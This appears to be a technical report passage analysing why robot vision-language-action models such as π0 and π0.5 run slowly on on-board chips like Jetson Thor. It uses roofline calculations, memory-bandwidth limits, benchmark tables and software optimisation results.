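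Carlsmith keeps the cerebellum in his estimate because tasks such as neurosurgery and calligraphy probably depend on it. The cerebellum holds 80 percent of the brain's neurons, so leaving it out would cut the total by a factor of five at most, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. There is even less reason to leave it out when estimating for a robot that works with its hands. But a robot may need much less computing than the cerebellum for the same job, because its motors respond more predictably than muscles and its joint controllers already do part of the work.

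## Why can a chip with enough arithmetic still be too slow?

Jiang and colleagues calculate that Thor could run π0 at most 19 times a second, or once every 53 ms. They assume a peak of 400 TFLOP/s, which is higher than Thor's 16-bit peak of 258 TFLOP/s. At the assumed peak, the arithmetic would take only about 10 ms. The arithmetic units are idle for most of the 53 ms because the data they need hasn't arrived from memory.

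### Arithmetic time and memory time

A large model's weights (its parameters) don't fit beside an accelerator's thousands of arithmetic units, so the chip keeps the weights in separate memory and fetches them each time it needs them. The fetching speed depends on the number of connections to that memory and the speed of each. In the generation of stacked data-centre memory introduced in 2023, each stack has 1,024 connections that carry up to 9.8 gigabits per second each, or about 1,250 GB per second in total, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). The connections usually run along the edge of the chip, while the arithmetic units fill its area. Doubling a chip's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its edge, so it is easier to add arithmetic than bandwidth.

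Suppose a calculation takes F operations and has to fetch W bytes, on a chip with a peak of P operations per second and a bandwidth of B bytes per second. The arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds and the fetching at least W/B. A chip can fetch the next weights while it is still computing with the previous ones, so the two times overlap:

minimum time = the larger of F/P and W/B

This is the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson proposed in *Roofline* as a visual aid for programmers and chip designers. The name comes from a graph of the highest speed a chip can reach. The line slopes upwards where bandwidth is the limit, then flattens like a roof at the chip's arithmetic peak.

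The two times are equal when F/W, the calculation's arithmetic intensity (operations per byte fetched), equals P/B, the chip's balance point. If the intensity is below the balance point, memory bandwidth limits the speed, so faster arithmetic doesn't help. Above it, arithmetic is the limit. The table gives the balance points calculated from the specifications Jiang and colleagues use. The A100, H100 and B100 are data-centre chips.

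| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Balance point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | 400 | 270 | 1,481 |
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 1,008 | 164 |
| A100 | 312 | 2,039 | 153 |
| H100 | 989 | 3,350 | 295 |
| B100 | 1,750 | 8,000 | 219 |

Thor's balance point is by far the highest. Its memory is designed for low power consumption and has much less bandwidth than the other chips' memory. With the 258 TFLOP/s and 273 GB/s that Xu and colleagues list for Thor, the balance point is 945, still more than three times that of any other chip in the table.

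### Sharing each reading of the weights

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying numbers by its weights. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and each token needs two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. A chip that fetches a weight and uses it for only one token performs one operation per byte fetched, and using it for 100 tokens raises that to 100. So at 16 bits, the balance point is roughly the number of tokens that must share each fetch of the weights to keep the arithmetic units busy.

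Lower precision doesn't reduce this requirement on Thor. With 4-bit weights, Thor can read four times as many weights per second as with 16-bit weights, but its peak arithmetic rate is also four times as high. An inference can take as little as a quarter of the time, but about 945 tokens must still share each read of the weights before arithmetic becomes the limit.

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. With a single user, each reading of the weights therefore produces only one token. A data centre can use each reading to compute the next token for many users. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) modelled this for Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 128 chips. Serving many users instead of one reduced each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, but the system produced almost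 30 times as many tokens for the same power.

Batching has limits even in a data centre, because the chips also have to read a separate store of intermediate results (the KV cache) for each user's conversation. For the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, serving 32 users at once raises the arithmetic intensity to only about 42 operations per byte. With one or a few users, Davies and colleagues find that the chips use at most one percent of their capacity for matrix arithmetic.

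A robot's own computer has only one user, so it runs at batch size one. It could wait and process several sets of images together, but by then the first set would be out of date. The robot's advantage over a single chatbot user is that its images arrive as hundreds of tokens at once. π0's language model processes all 800 of its input tokens together, so they can share one reading of the weights. Ma and Patterson note that this stage, called prefill, is often limited by arithmetic in data centres. On Thor, 800 tokens are still too few for arithmetic to be the limit.

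### π0 on five chips

The language model has 1.98 billion parameters. With the specifications that Jiang and colleagues assume for Thor, the two times are:

arithmetic: 1.98e9 parameters × 2 operations × 800 tokens ÷ 400e12 operations per second ≈ 8 ms

memory: 1.98e9 parameters × 2 bytes ÷ 270e9 bytes per second ≈ 15 ms

The language model therefore needs at least 15 ms, and the arithmetic units are idle for almost half of that time. Making them twice as fast would not reduce the total, but doubling the memory bandwidth would cut it to about 8 ms, at which point arithmetic would become the limit. With Thor's listed peak of 258 TFLOP/s, the arithmetic takes 12 ms, so memory is still the limit, but by a smaller margin.

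An older robot computer, the Jetson AGX Orin, is limited by arithmetic rather than memory. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) puts its peak at about 43 TFLOP/s and its bandwidth at about 203 GB per second. At those speeds, the arithmetic for π0's language model would take at least 74 ms and reading the weights 20 ms. The report assumes that software can reach only 40 percent of the arithmetic peak, and finds that π0.5, a successor to π0, approaches or exceeds Orin's limit at only 5 Hz. Thor has at least six times as much arithmetic capacity as Orin but only about a third more bandwidth, so memory is the limit on Thor.

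Jiang and colleagues built VLA-Perf, a calculator that applies the roofline formula to each operation in the network and adds up the times. It also counts the intermediate results that the chip writes to memory and reads back, so its figure for the language model on Thor is 20 ms instead of 15 ms. The table shows its results for π0 with three cameras, 50 actions per chunk and ten denoising steps, which refine random numbers into actions.

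| Chip | Encoding the images | Language model | Generating actions | Total | Inferences per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | 6.1 ms | 20.3 ms | 26.2 ms | 52.6 ms | 19 |
| RTX 4090 | 4.0 ms | 19.8 ms | 7.3 ms | 31.1 ms | 32 |
| A100 | 2.1 ms | 10.5 ms | 3.6 ms | 16.2 ms | 62 |
| H100 | 0.7 ms | 3.3 ms | 2.1 ms | 6.2 ms | 163 |
| B100 | 0.4 ms | 1.9 ms | 0.9 ms | 3.2 ms | 314 |

The RTX 4090 has less than half of Thor's assumed arithmetic speed, yet it runs π0 two-thirds faster. The two chips take about the same time to run the language model, which is limited by arithmetic on the 4090 and by memory on Thor. Almost all the difference comes from generating the actions, where the 4090 is 3.6 times as fast, close to the 3.7-to-1 ratio of the chips' memory bandwidths.

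The action expert, the network that generates actions, is slow on Thor even though it has only 293 million parameters, about a seventh as many as the language model. Thor has to read the network's weights, about 0.6 GB, again for each of the ten denoising steps, which adds up to nearly 6 GB and takes about 22 ms. The arithmetic would take less than 1 ms because each step processes only about 50 tokens, one for each action.

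This also explains why longer action chunks add little inference time. VLA-Perf predicts that lengthening the chunk from 50 to 250 actions on a B100 would increase total inference time by only 11 percent, because the chip does not have to read the weights again for the extra actions. Increasing the denoising steps from 10 to 50 would more than double the inference time.

Not everyone agrees that memory is the limit here. Grover and colleagues describe robot models that use denoising as limited mainly by arithmetic and sustained power use. Ma and Patterson also list denoising as the one trend in data-centre models that mainly increases the need for arithmetic. However, Ma and Patterson are discussing models that refine a whole image or text at once, which may contain thousands of tokens, while an action chunk has far fewer. Xu and colleagues profiled the action experts of two robot models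 on Thor and found 20 to 150 operations per byte of weights, far below the balance point, so memory appears to be the limit at least for models like π0.

### Larger models and longer memories

Jiang and colleagues also calculated speeds for hypothetical larger versions of π0, in which they replaced its language model with larger ones and enlarged the other parts.

| Parameters | Jetson Thor | RTX 4090 | B100 |
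|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion (π0) | 19.0 Hz | 32.2 Hz | 314 Hz |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 Hz | 8.0 Hz | 74 Hz |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 Hz | does not fit | 40 Hz |
| 81.3 billion | does not fit | does not fit | 9.6 Hz |

Jiang and colleagues regard 10 Hz as acceptable. Thor can run π0 at almost twice that rate, but it runs a model about three times as large at well below 10 Hz. The B100 can run a model 30 times as large as π0 at close to 10 Hz.

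Faster arithmetic would help the largest model on the B100. The model's language part has 68.5 billion parameters, and processing 800 tokens would take about 63 ms of arithmetic but only 17 ms to read the weights. The same chip can therefore be limited by arithmetic in one part of a model and by memory bandwidth in another.

π0 acts on only the current images, so it can't remember where it put something a minute ago. To estimate the cost of a visual memory, Jiang and colleagues gave the model access to a KV cache of past images. Each remembered moment consists of three images.

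| Moments in memory | Size of the cache | Jetson Thor | RTX 4090 | B100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 GB | 19.0 Hz | 32.2 Hz | 314 Hz |
| 10 | 0.13 GB | 17.1 Hz | 25.7 Hz | 255 Hz |
| 100 | 1.3 GB | 8.1 Hz | 8.5 Hz | 88 Hz |
| 1,000 | 13.2 GB | 1.3 Hz | 1.1 Hz | 11.7 Hz |
| 10,000 | 132 GB | does not fit | does not fit | 1.2 Hz |

If the robot stored ten moments a second, 1,000 moments would cover only 100 seconds. The cache for them fits easily in Thor's 128 GB, but an inference takes 768 ms. About 490 ms of that goes to reading the cache, because each of the ten denoising steps reads all of it, which takes 49 ms. On the 4090 the limit is mostly arithmetic, because the model must compare the 768 tokens from the new images with 768,000 stored ones. These figures assume the robot keeps every token at full detail. A robot that stored only a few important images, or a short summary of each,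 would read much less memory and do much less arithmetic.

### How close does real code come?

VLA-Perf predicts the best possible speed by assuming that every operation reaches the chip's full arithmetic speed or full bandwidth, and that the software adds no delay. Jiang and colleagues compared its predictions with the measured speed of a version of π0 hand-tuned for the RTX 4090, described in *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). With one camera, the predicted time was 14.7 ms and the measured time was 20.0 ms. With three cameras, the predicted time was 30.4 ms and the measured time was 36.8 ms. The tuned code therefore reached 73 to 83 percent of the predicted speed.

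Most code falls much further short of its predicted speed. Before the tuning, a plain version of π0 took 105 to 114 ms on the same card, so it reached only 14 to 27 percent of that speed.

Some of the loss comes from work that doesn't divide evenly among the chip's processors. Ma and colleagues describe a matrix multiplication that splits into 144 equal blocks on the 4090, which has 128 processors. The first round uses every processor, but the second has only 16 blocks left, so 112 processors are idle. Dividing the work more evenly saved less than 0.1 ms per inference, but small losses like this can add up because a network contains many operations.

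The check on the 4090 is only weak evidence about Thor, where the predictions may be less accurate. Xu and colleagues measured π0.5 on Thor with highly optimised software. The denoising steps ran fairly close to the roofline limit, taking 1.6 to 1.8 times the minimum time, but the language model's prefill took 3.7 times the minimum. Half of the prefill time went on work other than multiplying by weights, such as comparing tokens with one another and converting numbers between formats. Better software could recover some of this time without changing the chip.

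### Steps that can't run at the same time

Even unlimited bandwidth and arithmetic would speed up only the work that uses them. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the total. If a fraction p of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If an accelerator runs a fraction p of the work s times faster, the whole job can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − p), however large s is. When p is 90 percent, even an infinitely fast accelerator makes the whole job only ten times faster.

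Xu and colleagues encountered this limit with GR00T N1.7, a robot model from Nvidia. Preparing its images and instructions on the CPU initially took 12 percent of each inference. After they optimised the neural network, inference took 46 ms, of which preparation took 39 percent, or about 18 ms. Even an infinitely fast accelerator would then make inference only 2.6 times faster, reaching about 56 Hz, so 100 Hz would require faster preparation. About a third of the preparation time is spent repeatedly waking idle CPU threads, which a different software setting avoids, and the rest runs on a single core.

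Some of the accelerator's work also has to happen in order. A network's second layer needs the output of the first, and each denoising step starts from the result of the previous one. These sequences are longest in models that generate actions one token at a time, as a chatbot generates text. A chunk of 50 actions for a robot with 14 joints takes 700 tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it.

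Jiang and colleagues compared this design with denoising on a B100. Writing 700 tokens with π0's language model would take 328 ms. Inference with ten denoising steps takes 3.2 ms in total, of which the steps take less than 1 ms. Each token takes just under half a millisecond, which is about how long the B100 needs to read the language model's weights. The arithmetic for all 700 tokens would take less than 2 ms if the chip could do it at full speed. Denoising is faster partly because the action expert is much smaller than the language model, but it was also faster in a version where the two were the same size.

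Designers can shorten the sequence by changing the model. Some models predict all 700 numbers in one pass, so they read the weights only once. Jiang and colleagues find this faster than denoising for chunks of up to ten actions, but slower for chunks of 50, which have enough tokens for arithmetic to become the limit. Designers can also train a model to use fewer denoising steps. Grover and colleagues cite OneDP, which replaces many steps with one and reportedly increased a robot model's rate from about 1.5 Hz to more than 60 Hz. A new design still has to produce equally good movements, which a roofline calculation doesn't measure.

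A sequence of operations takes time even if each one is tiny, because all the processors on a chip usually have to finish one operation before any of them can start the next. Ma and colleagues count 1,378 matrix multiplications in one inference of π0. To estimate the delay this waiting causes, they ran a trivial addition 1,378 times in a row on the 4090. Ordinary software added 12.9 ms. Recording the sequence in advance, so that the chip could replay it without instructions from the main processor, reduced the delay to 1.7 ms. The fastest method they tried reduced it to 0.9 ms.

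A 1.7 ms delay adds little to an inference that takes 27 ms on the 4090, but it would lengthen the B100's predicted 3.2 ms inference by about half. The B100's predicted 314 Hz is therefore probably further from what real code could achieve than the 4090's predicted 32 Hz.

### Splitting a model across several chips

If one chip has too little bandwidth, an engineer can try using several. VLA-Perf doesn't model this, because it runs each part of the robot model on a single chip. Only one of the two main ways to divide the work reduces latency.

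In pipeline parallelism, each chip runs a different part of the network. With π0 on three Thors, the first could encode the images, the second run the language model and the third generate the actions. The first could start on new images while the others worked on the old ones. The slowest part takes 26 ms, so the rate could double to 38 Hz. But each set of images still has to pass through all three chips, so the latency would be at least the original 53 ms plus the time to move data between chips. Jiang and colleagues estimate that sending the language model's KV cache over a 10-gigabit Ethernet cable takes about 12 ms.

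In tensor parallelism, the chips divide every layer between them. Each chip stores and reads only its share of the weights, so two chips have twice the bandwidth and can halve the reading time. The drawback is that each chip then has only part of the layer's result. The chips have to combine their parts before they can go on, so Davies and colleagues add a waiting time to the roofline formula:

time per token = the larger of arithmetic time and memory time + waiting time

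They assume three exchanges per layer. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 126 layers, so each token requires 378 exchanges. An exchange takes 0.2 microseconds in a small group of chips and 1.5 microseconds in a group of more than 16. The table shows the speeds they calculate for one user with a short conversation, and how the time per token divides under these assumptions.

| Chips | Reading from memory | Waiting for exchanges | Tokens per second |
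|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.6 ms | 0.08 ms | 86 |
| 32 | 2.9 ms | 0.57 ms | 290 |
| 128 | 0.7 ms | 0.57 ms | 776 |

Sixteen times as many chips produce tokens only nine times as fast. With 128 chips, waiting for exchanges between chips takes up more than 40 percent of the time, and adding chips doesn't shorten the wait. If an exchange always took 1.5 microseconds, no number of chips could produce more than about 1,760 tokens per second. The same waiting limits the gain from faster memory, and Davies and colleagues find that four times the bandwidth gives only about three times the speed.

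The messages between chips are small, so the delay before each one arrives matters more than how much data the link can carry. Ma and Patterson point out that engineers designed data-centre chip networks mainly for training, which moves large amounts of data and can tolerate more delay.

The same assumptions give a rough estimate for π0 on two Thors. Each inference runs the vision encoder's 27 layers and the language model's 18 once, and the action expert's 18 ten times, for a total of 225 layers and 675 exchanges. Dividing the work could save at most half of the 53 ms, or about 26 ms. At 0.2 microseconds each, the exchanges would take only 0.14 ms. Over 10-gigabit Ethernet, where Jiang and colleagues assume a delay of at least 50 microseconds per message, they would take at least 34 ms, which is more than the split saves, so two Thors would be slower than one. The split is worthwhile only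 with a dedicated, very fast link between the chips, and the second Thor would still increase the robot's power consumption by as much as 130 watts.

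## How fast do current robot models run on a robot's own hardware?

On a Jetson AGX Thor, π0.5 takes 405 ms per inference in PyTorch, a widely used library for running neural networks. This is about 2.5 inferences per second, well below the 10 Hz that Jiang and colleagues regard as acceptable. With heavily tuned software and lower-precision numbers, a slightly smaller version of the same workload takes 44 ms. Speed also depends heavily on the chip, and many of the fastest published results come from desktop graphics cards that can draw 450 watts or more.

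### Eighteen models on two small computers

Xu and colleagues timed 18 open VLAs, all released in 2025 or 2026, on Thor and on a computer with an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395 chip. The two machines have almost the same memory bandwidth but very different arithmetic speeds.

| | Jetson AGX Thor | AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | 8 TFLOP/s | 30 TFLOP/s |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 258 TFLOP/s | 59 TFLOP/s |
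| 8-bit arithmetic | 517 TFLOP/s | not listed |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 1,035 TFLOP/s | not listed |
| Memory bandwidth | 273 GB/s | 256 GB/s |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Ordinary processor (CPU) | 14 cores at 2.6 GHz | 16 cores at 5.1 GHz |
| Power | 40–130 W | 45–120 W |

Every model received the same two 256-by-256-pixel camera images, robot state and instruction from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated manipulation tasks. After 20 warm-up runs, Xu and colleagues timed up to 100 more and took the median. At first they switched off all optional speed-ups so that well-tuned models would have no advantage. One model can generate actions in two ways, which brings the total to 19 configurations. The table shows ten.

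| Model | Parameters | How it generates actions | Actions per inference | Latency on Thor | Latency on AMD | Time per action on Thor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | denoising | 30 | 77 ms | 206 ms | 3 ms |
| VLA-Adapter | 1.5 billion | all in one pass | 8 | 93 ms | 114 ms | 12 ms |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | denoising | 16 | 119 ms | 297 ms | 7 ms |
| SimpleVLA-RL | 7.5 billion | all in one pass | 8 | 129 ms | 446 ms | 16 ms |
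| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | denoising | 50 | 191 ms | 140 ms | 4 ms |
| π0.5 | 4.1 billion | denoising | 50 | 405 ms | 781 ms | 8 ms |
| MolmoAct2 | 5.4 billion | denoising | 10 | 553 ms | 459 ms | 55 ms |
| MolmoAct2 | 5.4 billion | token by token | 10 | 1,275 ms | 1,830 ms | 128 ms |
| DeepThinkVLA | 2.9 billion | written reasoning, then actions | 10 | 2,396 ms | 5,828 ms | 240 ms |
| VLA-0 | 3.8 billion | token by token | 8 | 6,293 ms | 17,889 ms | 787 ms |

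Only X-VLA and VLA-Adapter reached 10 Hz on Thor, and no configuration did on the AMD computer. Xu and colleagues use an easier test, less than 50 ms per action, which ten of the 19 configurations passed on Thor and nine passed on the AMD computer.

A model can have a low time per action and still react slowly, because time per action measures throughput. π0.5 needs less time per action than VLA-Adapter, but each inference takes more than four times as long. The difference in reaction time is even larger if the robot finishes each chunk of actions before using a new image, as in both models' LIBERO set-ups. π0.5 executes all 50 of its actions, which takes 2.5 seconds at LIBERO's 20 actions per second, while VLA-Adapter executes eight in 0.4 seconds. Thor could run π0.5 six times in those 2.5 seconds, so the robot would react much sooner only if its designers made it replace each chunk earlier,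 not if they gave it a faster chip.

### Why steps matter more than size

Parameter count explained only 9 percent of the variation in latency on Thor and 15 percent on the AMD computer. GR00T N1.7 and VLA-0 are similar in size, but VLA-0 takes 53 times as long on Thor. VLA-0 outputs its actions as decimal numbers, which takes 208 tokens, and each token requires a pass through its language model. Generating these tokens takes up 99 percent of the inference time, at about 30 ms per pass. GR00T needs only a few denoising steps of about 16 ms each.

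Xu and colleagues describe the time for generating actions as a product:

time to generate actions ≈ number of steps × time per step

Here, a step in generating actions means one denoising step, one token, or one pass that produces the whole chunk of actions. On Thor, a denoising step took between 4 and 107 ms and a token between 20 and 52 ms. The number of steps varied much more, from one to over 200. Generating the actions took the longest of the seven stages in 14 of the 19 configurations.

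MolmoAct2 provides the cleanest comparison because it can generate actions either token by token or by denoising, using the same weights. Token-by-token generation took 2.3 times as long. In DeepThinkVLA, writing out the reasoning took about 91 percent of the time. Skipping it cut latency from 2,396 to 142 ms, but Xu and colleagues warn that tests would be needed to see whether the robot still completes its tasks.

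Models that generate tokens can also have unpredictable latency, because the number of tokens may depend on the scene. Across 24 frames from one task, the latency of four such configurations varied by 12 to 122 percent. A robot with a fixed deadline has to allow for the slowest case.

Larger models still take longer to run when the design stays the same. OpenVLA-OFT and VLA-Adapter both generate all their actions in one pass, but OpenVLA-OFT has about five times as many parameters and takes 2.7 times as long. Jiang and colleagues found that latency grows roughly in proportion to size, but they were scaling up a single design, so their finding doesn't conflict with these measurements.

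### How π0.5 became seven times faster

Xu and colleagues then optimised two of the models. For π0.5 they used a smaller workload, with ten actions instead of 50 and two image inputs instead of three. This took 318 ms on Thor before optimisation.

The first improvement was to compile the model. Ordinary PyTorch makes the CPU start each small operation separately, about 13,000 times per inference. Compiling the whole model reduced this to 15 starts and moved some 32-bit multiplications to a faster, less precise format, which cut the latency to 128 ms. The second was to replace PyTorch with FlashRT, a program written for running VLAs. FlashRT combined neighbouring operations and ran the remaining 32-bit parts of the model at 16 bits, which brought the latency down to 73 ms. The third was to store the weights at lower precision, with 4-bit numbers in part of the language model and 8-bit numbers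 in most of the rest. This reduced the latency to 44 ms, or about 22 inferences per second. Together, the three changes made π0.5 run 7.2 times faster.

Some of this gain comes from switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, on which Thor does arithmetic about 30 times as fast. The switch cut X-VLA's time from 646 ms to 77 ms and hardly changed its actions.

Other changes did affect the actions. Xu and colleagues compared the actions on 11 frames, using a similarity measure where 1 means two sets of actions point in the same direction. The similarity never fell below 0.998 with 8-bit weights, but it fell as low as 0.93 with the 4-bit version. Compiling π0.5 could reverse the command to the gripper. Xu and colleagues compared only the actions, so it is unclear how often the faster versions would fail at a task.

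FlashRT works for only two of the 18 models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and only on Nvidia's chip. It cut GR00T's latency from 119 to 46 ms. On the AMD computer, compiling was the only option and cut π0.5's latency from 631 to 347 ms.

In the table above, SmolVLA ran faster on the AMD computer than on Thor before compiling, even though Thor has more than four times as much 16-bit arithmetic speed. This is probably because the AMD computer's faster CPU cores started the small operations sooner. Compiling removes most of the CPU's work, and the compiled model ran faster on Thor, taking 66 ms compared with 78 ms on the AMD computer.

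### Does slow inference make robots fail?

*Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, due to appear at a conference in April 2027) tested how inference delays affect success. Four models ran on real chips (Thor, the older Jetson AGX Orin and the RTX 4090 desktop card) while a simulated robot arm carried out the actions. The robot attempted 40 LIBERO tasks 30 times each for every combination of model, chip and timing setting, for a total of 43,200 attempts.

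The table shows the time from sending an observation to receiving the actions. Jung and colleagues took the slowest time in each attempt and averaged these across attempts. They compiled the first three models but not Cosmos-Policy, which generates video.

| Model | RTX 4090 | Jetson AGX Thor | Jetson AGX Orin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 143 ms | 127 ms | 207 ms |
| π0.5 | 136 ms | 181 ms | 457 ms |
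| OpenVLA-OFT | 149 ms | 307 ms | 528 ms |
| Cosmos-Policy | 443 ms | 1,023 ms | 2,558 ms |

The robot started each new inference before it had finished its current chunk. For π0.5, whose chunks had ten actions, it started with one, three or five actions left. Jung and colleagues set the robot's pace so that these remaining actions would take 1.5 times the delay in the table. On Thor, this gave 271 ms per action with one action left and 54 ms with five.

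Starting earlier let the robot finish its tasks up to 3.9 times faster, but it lowered the success rate with every model on every chip, by as much as 56 percentage points. On the RTX 4090, the success rates of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT fell 15 to 20 points between the slowest and fastest settings, while those of GR00T and Cosmos-Policy fell 31 to 49.

The robot always had 1.5 times the delay to finish its remaining actions, so the wait between the image and the first action based on it was the same at every setting. But at the fastest setting, the π0.5 robot completed five actions during the wait instead of one, so the losses seem to come from how much the robot does while the computer is working. A robot with a slow computer can compensate by moving slowly. On Thor, π0.5 succeeded in 95.7 percent of the long tasks at 271 ms per action, less than a fifth of LIBERO's usual pace.

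A faster chip lets the robot move faster with less risk. On the RTX 4090, π0.5 ran at 68 ms per action with only three actions left and succeeded in 93 percent of the long tasks. On Thor, the same setting took 90 ms per action. But Jung and colleagues adjusted the robot's pace to each chip, so they didn't measure how success rates would differ if every robot had to move at the same speed. That matters for tasks where the robot can't slow down, such as catching a falling cup. Their simulation also leaves out real cameras and physical disturbances.

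### Faster results on desktop cards

Ma and colleagues had a robot catch an object. Their tuned version of π0 takes 27.3 ms with two cameras on an RTX 4090, which is fast enough to process every frame from a 30 Hz camera. At 34 ms, it would occasionally have to skip a frame.

In one test, a gripper dropped a marker pen and a second gripper below had to close at the right moment to catch it. After training on hundreds of recorded catches, π0 caught the pen every time. The whole system could react in under 200 ms, about as fast as an average person in the same test. A pen falls about 20 cm in 200 ms. With the untuned version of π0, which takes about 80 ms longer, the pen would fall 38 cm.

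Inference was only a small part of the 200 ms limit, so the camera, the gripper and the connections between them may well have taken longer than the model. The task was also narrow, since the model mainly had to decide when to close the gripper. Still, the result is good evidence that a VLA with billions of parameters can control a fast movement, at least on a card that draws up to 450 watts.

*ActionFlow* (Dai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) speeds up OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that generates each action one token at a time. It processes the newest image together with the unfinished actions for earlier images, so that it reads the weights once for all of them. This raised the rate from 1.25 to 3.20 actions per second on Orin, a computer used in robots, and from 7.62 to 19.45 on an RTX 5090 desktop card.

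ActionFlow raises the action rate but also increases latency. An OpenVLA action has seven tokens, and with ActionFlow each token has to wait for the next combined pass. On Orin a pass takes 313 ms, so an action arrives about 2.2 seconds after its image, compared with 0.8 seconds without ActionFlow. On the RTX 5090 the delay grows from 131 to about 360 ms. Dai and colleagues report similar success rates on LIBERO with and without the method, but a robot that had to react to something unexpected would be better off without it.

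*TurboVLA* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a much smaller model, with 0.2 billion parameters and no large language model. A small text encoder processes the instruction, an image encoder processes the camera images, and a few layers combine their outputs before a decoder produces the actions. The model takes 31.2 ms on an RTX 4090, or 7.4 ms after optimisation. It succeeded in 97.6 percent of 2,000 simulated LIBERO attempts, compared with 96.9 percent for π0.5. On a real arm, it succeeded in 87.5 percent of attempts at four tasks, about as often as π0.5.

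LIBERO is a weak test of language understanding, so it shows little of what TurboVLA gives up. When Xie and colleagues replaced the written instruction with a code for each task, the model still succeeded 96.6 percent of the time. They say they didn't design TurboVLA for open-ended commands such as "clean the room", which require the robot to work out the steps.

TurboVLA's speed advantage also depends on how well each model's software is tuned. Xie and colleagues measured π0 at 219 ms on the RTX 4090, eight times as long as the 27 ms that Ma and colleagues achieved on the same type of card. Their set-ups weren't identical, but most of the gap is probably due to tuning. The tuned π0 is slightly faster than the unoptimised TurboVLA but takes almost four times as long as the optimised version.

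Xie and colleagues timed TurboVLA only on the desktop card. Thor has about a quarter of that card's memory bandwidth. If the optimised model slowed down in proportion, it would take about 27 ms on Thor, a rate of 36 Hz. This is only a rough guess, because the speed of a model this small may depend more on software and the CPU than on bandwidth.

### Models that predict video

World action models, which predict video of the future and derive their actions from it, are much slower. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, a world action model from Nvidia with 14 billion parameters. In tests with real robots, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as leading VLAs on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar environments. Without optimisation, each inference would take more than five seconds. Optimisations made the model 38 times faster,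 so it runs about seven times a second.

A robot would struggle to carry enough hardware to run DreamZero at 7 Hz. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights take up 28 GB. They fit easily in Thor's memory, but each denoising step has to read all of them, which would take 103 ms. At 7 Hz, each inference must finish within 143 ms, so there would be no time for a second step. Storing the weights as 4-bit numbers would cut the reading time to 26 ms, but the arithmetic would still take too long.

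Cosmos-Policy, the video model that Jung and colleagues tested, shows how much arithmetic is involved. It has about 2 billion parameters, processes 7,056 tokens at once and uses five denoising steps:

2e9 parameters × 2 operations × 7,056 tokens × 5 steps ≈ 1.4e14 operations

This computation takes at least 0.55 seconds at Thor's 16-bit peak, while reading the weights five times takes about 0.07 seconds. The measured delay was about one second. If DreamZero processed as many tokens, a single step would take 0.77 seconds at Thor's 16-bit peak and 0.19 seconds at its 4-bit peak, so even one step would be too slow for 7 Hz.

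Extra arithmetic speed would therefore help a video model far more than it would help π0. It might also make robots more capable. Ye and colleagues found that larger video models predicted better video, which led to better actions.

### Is memory or software the limit?

VLA-Perf, the calculator built by Jiang and colleagues, predicts that memory bandwidth limits every stage of π0 on Thor. Xu and colleagues find that bandwidth limits only the stages that process few tokens, such as denoising, and attribute most of the remaining delays to software. Wenqi Jiang is an author of both papers.

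Much of the disagreement comes from the difference in method. VLA-Perf assumes perfect software, so the only limits it can show are arithmetic and memory. Xu and colleagues calculated the same minimum times and then compared them with measurements. The table shows their results for the fastest version of π0.5 on Thor, assuming ten denoising steps.

| Stage | Minimum for arithmetic | Minimum for memory | Measured |
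|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 0.9 ms | 1.5 ms | 5.7 ms |
| Language model | 2.5 ms | 4.2 ms | 15.2 ms |
| Denoising | 0.2 ms | 11.8 ms | 19.2 ms |

Memory access takes longer than arithmetic in every row, as VLA-Perf predicts. But the minimum memory times add up to only 17.5 ms, while the measured times add up to 40 ms. Better software could therefore cut the time by more than half on the same chip.

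The two papers assume different 16-bit peaks for Thor, 400 and 258 TFLOP/s, but this explains little of their disagreement, because memory limits the speed of π0's language model with either figure.

The measurements also suggest that VLA-Perf's speeds for Thor are optimistic. VLA-Perf predicts 53 ms for π0 with three cameras. Xu and colleagues found that π0.5 in FlashRT at 16 bits takes about 48 ms plus 12.6 ms per camera, or 86 ms for three cameras. The two models differ slightly, and the measured version generates fewer actions, but well-tuned 16-bit software probably runs closer to 12 Hz than to the predicted 19 Hz.

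Jung and colleagues tested the hardware limits by slowing down parts of Thor. Cutting the accelerator's clock speed by a factor of 3.6 made the stages of inference 1.3 to 2.3 times slower. Cutting the memory's clock speed by a factor of 6.4 made them 3.3 to 4.7 times slower. Memory matters a great deal on Thor, but this test can't rule out software as the limit at normal speed, because with less than a sixth of the usual bandwidth, memory could become the limit even in a stage where software had been causing most of the delay.

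The table gives a rough idea of what π0.5 would need to reach 100 Hz on a chip like Thor. Perfect software would bring the three stages down to 17.5 ms, or 57 Hz. Doubling the memory bandwidth as well would cut that to about 9 ms. Of the 10 ms available at 100 Hz, that would leave less than 1 ms for preparing the images and everything else, which now takes about 4 ms. A model with fewer denoising steps would need less bandwidth.

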